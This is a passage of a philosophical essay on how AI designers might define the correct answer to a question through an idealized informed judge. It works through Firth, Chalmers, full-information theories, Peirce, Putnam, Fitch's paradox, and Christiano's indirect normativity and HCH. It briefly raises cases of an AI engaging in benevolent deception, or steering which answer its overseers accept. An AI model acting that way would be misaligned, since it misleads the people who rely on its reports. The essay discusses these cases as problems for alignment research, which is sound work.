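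Following the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, Ben-Moshe tries to derive the ideal from ordinary social life. People learn to see themselves as others see them. They find that actual onlookers are sometimes misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine one who is well informed and has nothing to gain. In a slaveholding society, this imagined spectator might consider "everyone concerned" and still have only slaveholders in mind. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, for whom "everyone" means everyone the action affects. He also recognises a further challenge, which is that people judging whether this standard is good seem to need another standard to guide them.

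Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), lets people's own ideals supply the standard, in layers:

1. Psychologically healthy humans consider certain traits ideal.
2. People who have those traits are semi-ideal observers.
3. The semi-ideal observers consider certain traits ideal, perhaps different ones.
4. People who have *those* traits are the ideal observers, and an act is right if and only if a virtuous one would declare it so.

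Each step depends on what somebody considers ideal, which is a question for psychology, so nobody has to know beforehand which traits a good judge should have. The second layer also allows for correction. For example, ordinary people might admire both knowledge and confidence, but the knowledgeable, confident people they pick out might realise that confidence is overrated.

The outcome still depends on the values people start with. People brought up to admire ruthless chiefs might choose ruthless semi-ideal observers, who might choose ruthless ideal ones. Kawall could exclude them if they aren't psychologically healthy, but "healthy" may contain a moral judgment. American psychiatrists, for example, classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Layers seem to reduce the circularity and confine it to the word "healthy", where it is easier to examine, but they don't quite remove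 it.

### Why the device doesn't transfer easily to the diamond

Firth can use the distinction between moral and non-moral facts because it seems possible to describe the doctor's lie in full without mentioning that it was wrong. The location of the diamond is a non-moral fact, so Firth's observer already knows it, and his verdict on it is trivial. To leave the answer out as Firth does, a designer would have to supply every fact except where the diamond is.

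It's hard to say which facts that leaves. If she deletes only "the diamond is gone", the list may still include "a thief sold the diamond in Antwerp this morning". If she deletes every statement that implies the answer by itself, the list can still contain "either the diamond is gone or the vault is on fire" and "the vault is not on fire", which together imply it. She could delete one statement from each such pair, but she has no basis for choosing which one, and she may hide the facts about the fire. If she deletes everything that bears on the diamond at all, she also deletes the hole in the roof, and a thief can fool the judge again.

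A better approach is to limit the vocabulary of the list. The designer picks a few subjects, such as physics, and includes every truth that can be stated in their terms. Since "diamond" isn't a term of basic physics, no statement on the list mentions the diamond. The judge has to use facts about particles to work out where the diamond is. This works only if the truths on the list contain enough information to settle every other question.

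### Chalmers's base facts

Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, defends the claim that a limited vocabulary is enough. He starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a sufficiently powerful intellect could deduce everything from the laws of nature and the positions of all things at one moment. That information is probably too little. If the laws involve chance, it leaves the future open. Many philosophers also doubt that physical information would tell the intellect what seeing red is like, or that today is Tuesday. Chalmers responds by adding to the list, which he abbreviates as PQTI:

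- P contains the physical truths, including the laws of nature and the arrangement of matter throughout space and time.
- Q contains the truths about conscious experience, such as what it is like to be the guard watching the vault door.
- T adds, roughly, "that's all".
- I contains indexical truths, which tell the reasoner who she is and what time it is now.

The claim is that for every truth M, an ideal reasoner could know the following a priori, that is, without relying on any experience:

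PQTI → M

In other words, if the base facts hold, then so does M. Chalmers calls M "scrutable" from the base. He requires the base to be *compact*: it must use only a few families of expressions, ideally fewer than about ten, and contain no trivializing mechanisms. Examples of such mechanisms are a single enormous number that encodes every truth in English and a list of propositions with "is true" after each. Without this requirement, a designer could hide "the diamond is gone" in such a number and claim to have left it out.

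When a definition puts the informed judge inside the world she is judging, her knowledge can change the correct answer. The conditional form avoids this problem. Suppose a thief hid the diamond and then died, so nobody knows where it is. The correct answer to "does anybody know where the diamond is?" is no. But a fully informed asker would know, so in her world the answer would be yes. Chalmers's reasoner considers the actual world from outside and concludes that if the base facts are as listed, nobody knows where the diamond is.

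Chalmers illustrates the claim with an imagined device called a Cosmoscope. As deRosset (2015) describes it in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, the device maps matter and energy at any scale, anywhere in space and time. It also lets the user imagine any subject's experience from the inside, calculates what would have happened in other circumstances, and shows where the user is and what time it is.

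Suppose a vault's owner has an instrument that shows where atoms are and where they have been, without displaying the word "diamond". He uses the indexical facts to identify which of the world's vaults is his. When he points the instrument at his pedestal, he sees no crystal of carbon atoms there and a sheet of printed paper in front of the camera. Looking back to yesterday, he sees the crystal leave through the roof. If the thief had left another real diamond in its place, a snapshot of the present might have misled the owner, but he could still have seen the swap in the history.

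He also needs T. P, Q and I give him no crystal on the pedestal, but strictly they don't add that nothing else exists. Chalmers calls a truth positive if adding things to the world could not make it false, and one version of T holds that every positive truth follows a priori from P, Q and I. The owner can then reason as follows:

1. If "there is a diamond on the pedestal" is true, it is a positive truth, because adding things to the world could not make it false.
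2. It doesn't follow a priori from P, Q and I.
3. By T, every positive truth does follow from them.
4. So there is no diamond on the pedestal.

This version of T contains the word "truth", which would be a problem for anyone hoping to define truth by the reasoner's verdict. Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* also describes T as a sentence to the effect that the actual world is a minimal one satisfying the rest of the list. That can probably be explained without the word "truth", as "nothing exists beyond what the list requires".

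### What the base facts give a designer, and what they assume

The list contains no facts about diamonds as such, so the asker has to use her own concepts to judge what counts as a diamond. She can do this without a definition. Philosophers have failed for decades to agree on a definition of knowledge, but people who hear a detailed story can usually tell whether somebody in it knows something. Chalmers thinks this ability to sort cases, given enough information and reasoning, is central to a word's meaning. For the question about depression, the base includes facts about the patient's behaviour, her brain and what her days feel like to her. The asker's concepts may leave some cases open, such as the half diamond, but Chalmers can accept this by restricting his claim to statements that are determinately true.

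A defender of this definition therefore has a reason to let ordinary truth settle the base facts and to use a judge only to decide how the asker's words apply to them. A philosopher who takes truth to be more basic than judgment could agree with nearly all of this.

The base facts still have to be true. If the reasoner receives the complete list for a world in which no theft occurred, she will reason just as well and conclude that the diamond is on the pedestal. Nothing in her reasoning will show her that the list describes the wrong world. A designer who uses Chalmers's claim to define the intended answer therefore has to specify "the base facts of the *actual* world", and can't use the judge's verdict to explain what makes them actual. If the question is about a base fact, such as the mass of a particle, the case is trivial again, because she reads the answer off the list.

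Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. He allows the base to include truths about the distant past that nobody could ever know or verify. He leans towards a correspondence view of truth, and thinks most of his arguments are compatible with other views. His claim is also about what a reasoner could *know*, and a person can know only what is true, so it would make a poor definition of truth.

If physics and experience leave moral questions open, Chalmers suggests adding moral principles to the base. Firth instead keeps moral facts off the list because the observer's reaction is supposed to settle them. If a designer followed Chalmers here, the correct answer to "was the lie wrong?" would come from the added principles rather than from the observer's reaction.

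### Objections to Chalmers's claim

deRosset finds the Cosmoscope persuasive up to a point. Since its user can look over the shoulder of anyone who ever discovered anything, it plausibly lets her know whatever they came to know. He doubts that she could do this a priori. A designer should care about the difference, because if the reasoner needs evidence beyond the base, someone has to choose that evidence, and the problem of selecting information returns.

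deRosset's example is the discovery that the temperature of a fluid is the average energy of motion of its molecules. The example takes temperature to be whatever best plays a certain role, such as making thermometers rise and causing sensations of heat. The base describes molecules that play this role. But there could also be a "caloric fluid", a substance outside the vocabulary of physics, that carried the effects of molecular motion and played the role better. P, Q and I don't exclude this fluid, and T doesn't clearly exclude it either. T helps with positive truths and with the denials of positive claims, but claims about what *best* plays a role are neither. He compares them to "the tallest person is male". Adding a very tall woman to the world could make this false, and adding an even taller man could make its denial false.

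deRosset thinks scientists rule out caloric fluid because they are entitled to assume that the causes of such effects have a simple structure. Chalmers answers that PQTI plausibly describes a simple world, so the reasoner can work out that the world is simple. deRosset replies that a world with caloric fluid could also be fairly simple overall, and that the reasoner needs the world to be simple in this particular respect. He allows that a different version of T might solve the problem.

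The same doubt would apply to "diamond" if the word meant whatever substance best explains what jewellers observe. Christiano and colleagues suspected that people need a preference for simple models to choose among consistent stories, and deRosset's argument suggests that even a judge who knows every base fact may need one. She would rely on it much less here than in the vault with two questions, since she already knows where every carbon atom is. But a designer who wanted a complete specification would have to include this preference, and would probably choose it because simpler explanations are more often true.

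Leuenberger (2017), in *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, argues that Chalmers's strategy has a basic logical problem. A made-up case suggests the kind of difficulty that combining vocabularies can cause. Suppose the physical truths establish that exactly one of two vaults contains a carbon crystal, and the ownership truths establish that exactly one of the vaults is mine. Both lists can be complete in their own terms and still leave open whether *my* vault contains the crystal. The lists can be connected if each vault has a description that both can use, such as its location. One remedy Leuenberger discusses is to assume that the fundamental structure of the world lacks certain symmetries. This would presumably help because things in a less symmetrical world are easier to tell apart by description.

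Another difficulty comes from the sentence "this sentence is not scrutable from the base facts". If it is true, it is a truth that nobody can work out from the base facts. If it is false, it is scrutable, so a falsehood follows from true base facts. Chalmers replies that one can construct such a sentence against any theory on which truth coincides with some other property. He expects whatever solves the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") to solve this one too. His reply seems fair, and questions about diamonds don't refer to their own answers.

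## What full information would do to the person who judges

A list of base facts is useless until somebody takes it in, and a person who took in that many facts would be unlike anyone who has ever asked a question. Between 1988 and 1995, four philosophers raised this problem for full-information theories. Sobel, one of the four, later recalled that none of them could see how to give a person a "perfect forecast" of all the lives open to her. They were writing about what is good for a person, so only some of what they said applies to a factual question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

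### Presenting the same facts in different ways

Brandt's patient has to represent the relevant facts to himself repeatedly and vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, so "full information" does not name a single state of mind. The man who wants to be a lawyer could learn about the paperwork from a figure of 1,500 hours a year, from a film of one long afternoon at a desk, or from the memoir of a lawyer who found the work soothing. All of these could be accurate, and he might still want to be a lawyer after the memoir but not after the film. The order in which he encountered them might also change his verdict. Brandt can't tell him to use whichever presentation gives the paperwork its proper importance, because that would be a value judgment, which the therapy excludes.

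The same facts about the vault can also be presented in different forms. A judge could receive the positions of all the atoms as a table of numbers or as a three-dimensional picture. Almost anyone could see from the picture that the diamond is missing, but nobody could tell just by reading the table. With enough time and memory, though, the judge could draw the picture from the numbers using only geometry, and would then see that the diamond is gone. So for this question, the form of presentation affects whether she reaches the right answer but doesn't change what that answer is.

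If a designer defines the right answer as the true one, she can choose the picture over the table because it makes people more likely to be right. She can't give that reason if she defines the right answer by the judge's verdict. She then has to explain why the picture is an adequate presentation and the table isn't, and the obvious explanation is that the picture lets the judge see where the diamond is.

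The designer could instead count only the verdicts that a judge would reach from every accurate presentation, given time to convert one presentation into another. This seems to work well enough for atoms, although "accurate" still means "true to the facts". It works less well for the question of whether a patient is less depressed than last month. A chart of the patient's sleep and appetite might lead the asker to say yes, while a film of the patient's week might lead the same asker to say no, though both are accurate. Perhaps the question then has no yes-or-no answer. But if the designer wants one anyway, somebody has to choose the presentation, and if the AI chooses it, the AI can influence which answer counts as the intended one.

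### Knowing every life from the inside

Some facts about a life seem available only to a person who lives it. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel argued that no one can have this kind of knowledge about every life she might lead from a single standpoint. In his example, if a person went through each of her possible first kisses in turn, she could experience only the earliest as someone who had never kissed anyone.

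Making her forget each life before she starts the next would solve that problem, but then she would have nothing to compare at the end. If all her memories came back, she would have to weigh them from a standpoint different from those of the people who had the experiences. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes the difficulty as one of conflicting points of view. The person comparing the experiences would have to occupy these points of view at the same time, but experiencing an event from one excludes experiencing it from the other.

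Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the points of view a person would have in her different possible lives. She doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains why. A person can easily imagine choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because eating either one leaves her tastes unchanged. But if she has to choose whether to become attentive and sympathetic to other people or stubbornly insensitive to them, her choice will change what she is able to feel. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, and a judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

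Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such a judge to be impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. He also points out that the objection applies only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. A theorist could instead require everything the person is *capable* of knowing. According to Sobel, some defenders had already asked for less: Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. People also compare lives they haven't led, roughly and with some success, so perhaps a theory of a person's good needs only a rough ranking.

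These replies don't help much with the diamond. If the judge knows only what she can find out, a thief who leaves no trace will fool her again. If she must have no false beliefs, the definition uses the notion of falsity directly, and someone has to remove her belief that the diamond is safe on the grounds that the belief is false.

The original objection mostly doesn't carry over to the informed-judgment definition either. Learning that somebody cut a cable doesn't stop a judge from learning that the pane in front of the lens is new, and she can write both facts in a notebook. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a person with unlimited time might not see the point of hurrying home to a sick child, but the limits of human memory don't affect where a diamond is.

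The exception is questions about experience, which Chalmers's base facts also cover. Suppose the user of his Cosmoscope has imagined, from the inside, a million people's first day in a new job. She may no longer be able to imagine how that day feels to a nervous beginner. She could keep a written description, but it might not capture the feeling. Someone who needs to know what a depressed patient's days feel like might have the same trouble after sharing the days of every other patient in the world.

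### Whether the informed person speaks for the asker

Rosati's other objection would remain even if the bird's-eye view were possible. She holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Railton had accepted a similar condition, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can be well or badly off, calls the "resonance requirement". Rosati argues that becoming fully informed could break this connection. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, the informed version of her has to feel empathy. But if the actual woman has none, she may not be moved by what that version would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

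The actual woman might say that the informed person is "not really her", as Shemmer reports the objection. Rosati is unsure how much this shows. She allows that the informed person need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as her standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better one. But she also worries that a process that changes somebody so much could introduce repugnant traits. Beaulieu (1997) defends the full-information account against Rosati's related argument that it cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. He replies that it can if a person's ideals count among her motivations. The actual woman may lack empathy and still wish she were kinder, in which case the judgment of her empathetic version reflects something she already cares about.

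None of this matters when the question is where the diamond is. The answer can be correct even if the asker finds it unattractive, and someone else could give it, even the thief if he were honest. This could be evidence that the asker's verdict was never what made the answer correct.

Rosati's worry does apply to fixing what the asker's words mean, because there the judge has to speak for her. Suppose the asker, after sharing the experience of every patient in the world, comes to regard ordinary despair as mild and reserves "depressed" for the worst cases she has met. When she then says that her friend isn't depressed, she is no longer answering her original question. Whether she still uses the word in the same way matters much more here than whether she is still the same person. The designer has to tell whether the judge has corrected a mistake about her friend or changed her standard for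 calling someone depressed. This is easy when the asker learns that her friend was pretending to sleep well, but much harder when learning about other people changes what seems normal to her.

### Asking an adviser what is the case

Railton's idea of an adviser answers some of these objections, because the adviser doesn't have to recommend what he wants for himself. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed counterpart has discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. As an adviser, the counterpart doesn't have to recommend that the labourer prove theorems too.

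Shemmer objects that the adviser needs a standard for making this adjustment, and that Railton doesn't supply one. An informed man with a refined palate wants expensive wine for himself. He might advise his actual self against it, on the grounds that the actual man wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price, but that already relies on ideas about pleasure and well-being. Or he might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, which would suggest that he wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for him. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would exclude this. But to be benevolent towards somebody is to aim at his well-being, which is what the theory is trying to define. (Campbell could define his observer's benevolence by welfare because he was defining right action, but that isn't possible here.)

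Shemmer therefore considers other constraints, namely that the advice should be reasonable and that the adviser should in principle be able to justify it to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. For example, the informed self might have undergone a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He may want his actual self to convert too, but he can't show that converting would be reasonable for his actual self, and this limits what he can justifiably want for him. Shemmer thinks that only an interpretation along these lines is coherent, and that it conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

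Benevolence causes a different problem if a designer copies Railton too closely. The intended answer would then be what an informed asker would want the real asker to believe, and a kind adviser might want a frail owner to believe that the diamond is safe even if it isn't. *Position* (2026), a paper on what standards AI systems should follow, raises a similar objection to aiming AI at the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole. If such an AI concluded that an idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception, it would deceive people.

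The designer should therefore ask the adviser what is true, not what the asker ought to think. The adviser then needs no theory of well-being, and he doesn't have to be fond of the asker as long as he reports his conclusion.

### The conditional fallacy

Having an informed person judge somebody else's situation also repairs a logical error. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found the error in the work of several epistemologists, including Firth, and in John Rawls's definition of "good". (Alvin Plantinga later made a related argument about ideal inquirers.) The definitions at risk have this form:

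p if and only if the judge would say that p in condition C

Such a definition fails when putting the judge in condition C changes whether p is true. This was the problem with asking a fully informed person whether anybody knows where a hidden diamond is, and the same problem arises with "does the asker know where the diamond is?" The real asker has seen only the doctored footage, so the correct answer is no. If she were fully informed, she would know where it is and truthfully say yes.

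The informed asker is right about her own situation, but the question was about a different one.

The error can also affect questions that aren't about what anyone knows. If the asker had been fully informed, she would have called the police as soon as the thief came through the roof, and they would be in the vault now. The table compares her answers about this imagined situation with her answers about the real one.

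| Question | Informed asker judges her own situation | Informed asker judges the real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | no | no |
| Does the asker know where the diamond is? | yes | no |
| Would an empty pedestal surprise the asker? | no | yes |
| Are there police in the vault? | yes | no |

The answers in the last column are correct. If the police had also caught the thief and put the diamond back, the unrepaired definition would give the wrong answer even to the question about the pedestal.

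Let w be the real world and w* the imagined world in which the asker is fully informed. Let V(q, x, y) be the verdict she reaches in world x when she takes question q to be about world y. The unrepaired definition uses V(q, w*, w*), and the repaired one uses V(q, w*, w). Chalmers's conditional works similarly when his reasoner considers the actual world from outside.

The repaired definition requires the judge's information to describe w, the real situation. Telling her "everything that is true" isn't enough, because in w*, where she judges, it is true that she is fully informed and that the police have arrived. The designer has to specify the truths about w, including what the real asker has and hasn't seen, and these truths can't depend on the judge's verdict. "I" and "now" also have to refer to the real asker and the time of her question. Otherwise, when the judge considers "do I know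 where the diamond is?", she will answer for herself.

Knowledge adds a further requirement. Suppose the real asker has a hunch that the diamond is in Antwerp. To decide whether she knows where it is, the judge has to find out both whether she has good grounds for her hunch and whether the diamond is in Antwerp. So even the repaired verdict on what the asker knows depends on where the diamond is.

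A designer who uses a real judge instead of an imagined one faces the same problem. She might show the owner the empty pedestal and then ask him to grade the AI's answer to "does the owner know where the diamond is?" He has to remember correctly what he knew before the inspection and grade the answer by that.

### Which changes count as improvements

The repaired definition still depends on what an imaginary person would conclude, and there may be no fact about that. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) raises this doubt about what a fully informed person would want. He begins with cases where more information clearly seems to help. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it contains poison, and somebody who wants to see a man hanged changes her mind when she learns he is the defence attorney, not the accused. We can say what these people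 would want because we know roughly how people react to such news. Nobody knows how a person would react to learning the position of every particle in the universe. A human brain couldn't hold the information, so we have to imagine a different kind of brain, and different kinds might react differently.

A defender of a full-information theory can accept some of this. If some informed versions of a woman would prefer that she become a doctor and others that she become a farmer, perhaps neither life is better for her than the other. That reply doesn't work for the diamond. If some informed versions of a person would say that the diamond is on the pedestal and others that it isn't, some of them are wrong, because there is still a fact about where it is.

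There are many ways to enlarge a mind, and some would produce a judge who draws confident and absurd conclusions from an accurate list of atoms. The defender will probably say that all the informed judges would agree about the diamond because they all reason well. The definition therefore has to exclude the first kind of judge. It can specify more memory and speed in engineering terms, without mentioning truth, but these only help a judge who already tends to draw the right conclusions.

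Removing her biases is harder to specify. Suppose a judge suspects the guard whenever something goes missing from a vault. If guards hardly ever steal, her suspicion is a prejudice and removing it improves her judgment, but if they commit most vault thefts, it may be the most useful thing she knows about vaults. We can't tell whether the suspicion is a prejudice by examining her mind alone, because that depends on how often guards steal.

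People may be able to choose which version of themselves to trust about values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith is sceptical that an idealized self can provide a privileged standard of value, and suggests that people can instead choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical versions of themselves. The woman who lacks empathy could decide to take advice from a kinder version of herself, and her decision might be part of what gives that advice authority. But if the diamond has been stolen, its owner can't change that fact by deciding to trust the version of himself that believes it is safe.

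*Position* notes that Yudkowsky's phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence. The word "knew" shows this, since nobody can know something false. A designer could write "believed more" instead, but she would then need another way to exclude a judge whose additional beliefs come from reading many books on miasma, a false theory of disease.

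## Defining the answer by an ideal process of inquiry

A designer can exclude the reader of miasma books without using the word "knew" if she specifies how the judge forms his beliefs. She drops the word "informed", describes a procedure, such as an investigation, a debate or a long period of reflection, and counts whatever it produces as the intended answer. Similarly, a chess champion is whoever wins the championship match, and the organisers can write the rules without knowing who that will be. But the winner isn't necessarily the strongest player, who may have lost because of illness. The procedural definition works only if the procedure's result makes an answer correct, as winning the match makes someone champion. If correctness is instead like playing strength, the procedure can produce a wrong answer.

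### Peirce, Putnam and Wright

The best-known early version is C. S. Peirce's, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Peirce explains an idea by listing the practical effects we expect its object to have. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances won't scratch it. Real things, he thinks, have only one effect, which is to cause beliefs. To explain reality, he therefore has to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and he defines the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples is the speed of light, which different people study using the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, the aberration of starlight, or apparatus on Earth. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each person improves his method.

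Peirce's definition uses the words "agreed" and "investigate" instead of "true", so a historian could find out whether investigators agree without knowing whether they are right. But people can also settle their opinions by obeying an authority or keeping the beliefs they already have, and Peirce doesn't count either as investigation. In his account, "a force outside of themselves" carries investigators to the same conclusion, whatever they would like to believe. If that force is the facts, the definition already relies on facts. He could instead define investigation by listing methods, such as measuring, repeating and comparing, but then it would only be a hope, which is what he calls it, that these methods lead everyone to one opinion.

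The phrase "carried sufficiently far" raises a similar problem. Peirce considers the objection that he makes reality depend on what people think, and replies that it doesn't depend on what any finite number of people think. He says humanity might accept some arbitrary claim until it died out, but another species that investigated would eventually reach the true opinion. However long a mistake lasts, he can say that people stopped investigating too soon, because "sufficiently far" specifies no length of time. If the phrase means "until they reach the truth", the definition is circular.

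In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam identified truth with idealized rational acceptability, meaning that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for judging it. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which nobody can build but people can approximate. He later explained that he hadn't meant a single state in which people know everything. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, for example, someone only has to be in the study in good light, with good eyesight and a clear head.

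"Acceptable" does not imply "true", since people can be justified in accepting something false, but "ideal" may bring the notion of truth back in, for the reason Alston gave. By 1990 Putnam was saying that he had never meant to reduce truth to something simpler, and that truth and rational acceptability help to explain each other. Later in the 1990s he gave up the theory. One of his examples against it was the claim that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. Somebody could find out that this claim is false by meeting some, but if it is true, perhaps nobody could ever be justified in accepting it, because no search could cover the whole universe.

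Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) describes a property that doesn't require ideal conditions. He calls a claim superassertible if some state of information that people could reach warrants it, and every improvement of that state warrants it too. Let W(p, i) mean that information state i warrants claim p, and let j ≥ i mean that j is the same as i or improves on it. Then:

p is superassertible if and only if ∃i ∀j ≥ i: W(p, j)

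A claim is superassertible if people can reach a point where they have good grounds for it and nothing they could learn afterwards would take those grounds away. In the vault, the footage warrants the belief that the diamond is there. A scale that reads zero removes the warrant, and the discovery that the scale is broken restores it. The claim is superassertible only if such reversals would eventually stop and leave it warranted.

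"Warrant" avoids truth in the same way as "acceptable". "Improvement" may bring it back, because information most obviously improves by becoming more accurate. Wright could answer that people can apply working standards for better information, such as more observations and fewer arithmetic errors, without knowing where the diamond is. But then a perfect theft is a counterexample. If the thief left no trace that anyone could find, nothing people could learn would remove the warrant that the footage provides, so "the diamond is there" is superassertible but false. Wright doesn't claim that truth amounts to superassertibility for every subject. The view suits comedy much better than theft, since it's hard to believe that a joke could be funny if nobody could ever appreciate it.

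### Truths that inquiry cannot reach

Peirce recognizes that facts whose traces are lost would be a problem, and mentions the lost books of the ancients. He replies that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any question with a clear meaning would remain unanswered if people carried the investigation far enough. He points out that a few years earlier, nobody would have said that we could ever know what distant stars are made of.

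This is good advice for investigators, but a definition needs a guarantee that they would eventually agree. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon, puts it back at one o'clock and dies, and a fire then destroys the vault. If no trace survives, investigators may never agree on whether the diamond was on the pedestal at half past twelve. A defender of the definition could say that the question then has no correct answer, but the thief knew the answer. The defender could also imagine an investigator who was in the vault at half past twelve, but the thief might have stayed away if he had seen her.

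Peirce's essay also contains a tension. He imagines a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and claims that it wouldn't be false to call this diamond soft. In his view, what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question about how to arrange our language, not a question of fact. But people may never investigate an unopened vault either, and if what they would conclude isn't a question of fact, it can't settle whether a diamond is inside. Peirce revisited the example in 1905 and decided that the untouched diamond really was hard.

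In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a short proof that causes trouble for any theory on which every truth can be known. (An anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church, had suggested it.) Let Kp mean that somebody, at some time, knows that p. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a truth that nobody ever knows, and call it p. Then the conjunction "p, and nobody ever knows that p", or p ∧ ¬Kp, is also true.
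2. If every truth can be known, somebody could know this conjunction.
3. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so this person would know that p and would also know that nobody ever knows that p.
4. What a person knows is true, so nobody would ever know that p.
5. But this person would know that p, which is a contradiction.

So nobody could know the conjunction. Either some truths can't be known, or every truth is known by someone at some time. The second option is absurd, because there is surely a fact about how many specks of dust are in the vault, and nobody will ever count them.

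Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the last step needs classical logic. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow the step from "p is not false" to "p", so the proof shows only that p ∧ ¬Kp is never true, not that every truth is known to somebody. Even this weaker conclusion seems strange when applied to the dust. Neil Tennant instead limits the theory to claims that somebody could know without contradiction. Critics consider the limit ad hoc, but it might satisfy a designer, because it allows "the diamond is on the pedestal" and few owners ask about facts that nobody will ever know.

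Dorothy Edgington (1985) proposed that a person in another possible situation could know that, in the *actual* situation, p is true and nobody ever knows it. This resembles letting the informed asker judge the actual situation from outside. It also has a similar problem, because the person has to single out the actual situation from all the other possible ones, presumably by describing it accurately.

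Alvin Plantinga, in "How to Be an Anti-Realist" (1982), argued that theories like Putnam's imply that the ideal conditions already obtain. Suppose the theory says that, necessarily, a claim is true if and only if inquirers would accept it if conditions were ideal. One way to reach Plantinga's conclusion is this:

1. Suppose ideal conditions are possible but don't obtain, so the claim "conditions are not ideal" is true.
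2. By the theory, inquirers in ideal conditions would accept that claim.
3. Now consider the situation they would be in. The theory holds there too, and conditions there are ideal, so whatever the inquirers accept there is true there.
4. Conditions there would then be both ideal and not ideal, which is impossible.

So if ideal conditions are possible at all, they already exist. This conclusion is plainly false if the inquirers are human, but Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, thought a theist could accept something close to it, since God already knows everything.

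The argument exploits the conditional fallacy, since creating the ideal conditions changes whether the claim is true. Wright discussed a more modest theory, in which the true claims are the ones that inquirers accept, but only when conditions are actually ideal. This avoids the contradiction, but the theory doesn't cover an ordinary vault that nobody has investigated properly. Letting the inquirers judge the real situation from outside would also avoid the contradiction, but they would need accurate information about that situation, which the procedure was supposed to save us from having to specify.

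### A person deliberating in a simulation

In AI alignment, people have mostly proposed such procedures for questions of value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strategy of giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable, instead of a list of values, "indirect normativity". Christiano (2012) tried to make this strategy precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He claimed that, to his knowledge, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

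The proposal has three parts:

1. The designers measure a real person's brain and specify a mathematical model of it.
2. They specify a simulated environment in which this person has unlimited computing power and can think for as long as he needs.
3. The person eventually outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

The person can use his computers to work out how the AI would behave, and return a high number only if it would behave well. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which picks out one number even though that number is hard to compute. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, because it can reason about what the person would probably say, much as we can guess that he wouldn't approve of torture.

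This definition refers to a brain, an environment and an output, without mentioning truth, goodness or information, but choosing the brain, environment and output is difficult. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* observes that hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, so the designers might leave it out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about those who do. Each such choice could change the conclusion, and a designer who picks the version she thinks would reach better conclusions is using her own values as the standard.

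In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, one critic suggests that a person kept alone for decades might become resentful and answer out of spite. Christiano replies that somebody with unlimited computing power would start by making himself a pleasant place to work and creating colleagues. Critics answer that he might enjoy himself and never finish, and that keeping his own values and a whole society's from drifting is too much for one person. Christiano himself adds that the person would soon realise he exists only in a hypothetical situation, which might change his views about how much hypothetical people matter.

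Suppose a designer uses the same device to define the intended answer to a factual question. If the question is whether 8,633 is prime, the simulated person can work it out and report that 8,633 is 89 × 97. If the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, he can use unlimited computing power to simulate every possible vault, including those where a thief came and those where none did, but he can't compute which one his questioner owns. A participant in the same discussion makes the related point that nobody can create a self-contained map of the world, so the process has to include making observations.

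Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world in a way that shows where the observations would have to enter:

U(w) = the value a person would give to w after reflecting on it under ideal conditions

Here the world w is an input, and reflection can settle how good w is, given what w is like. A designer could write a similar formula for whether there is a diamond on the pedestal in w, and reflection would settle that too. But to get the answer for her own vault, she has to use the actual world as w.

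### Humans consulting copies of themselves

In 2016 Christiano described another procedure, called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine, so in effect he consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems, but he considered it the best way he had at the time to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

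To find out whether 8,633 is prime, Hugh only has to test the 24 primes up to 89, since the next prime, 97, is larger than the square root of 8,633. He can give each prime to a different copy of himself. Twenty-three copies report a remainder, and the copy with 89 reports that it divides 8,633 exactly, so the number is not prime. Each copy does only one division, and the process doesn't require anyone to spend centuries alone in a simulation.

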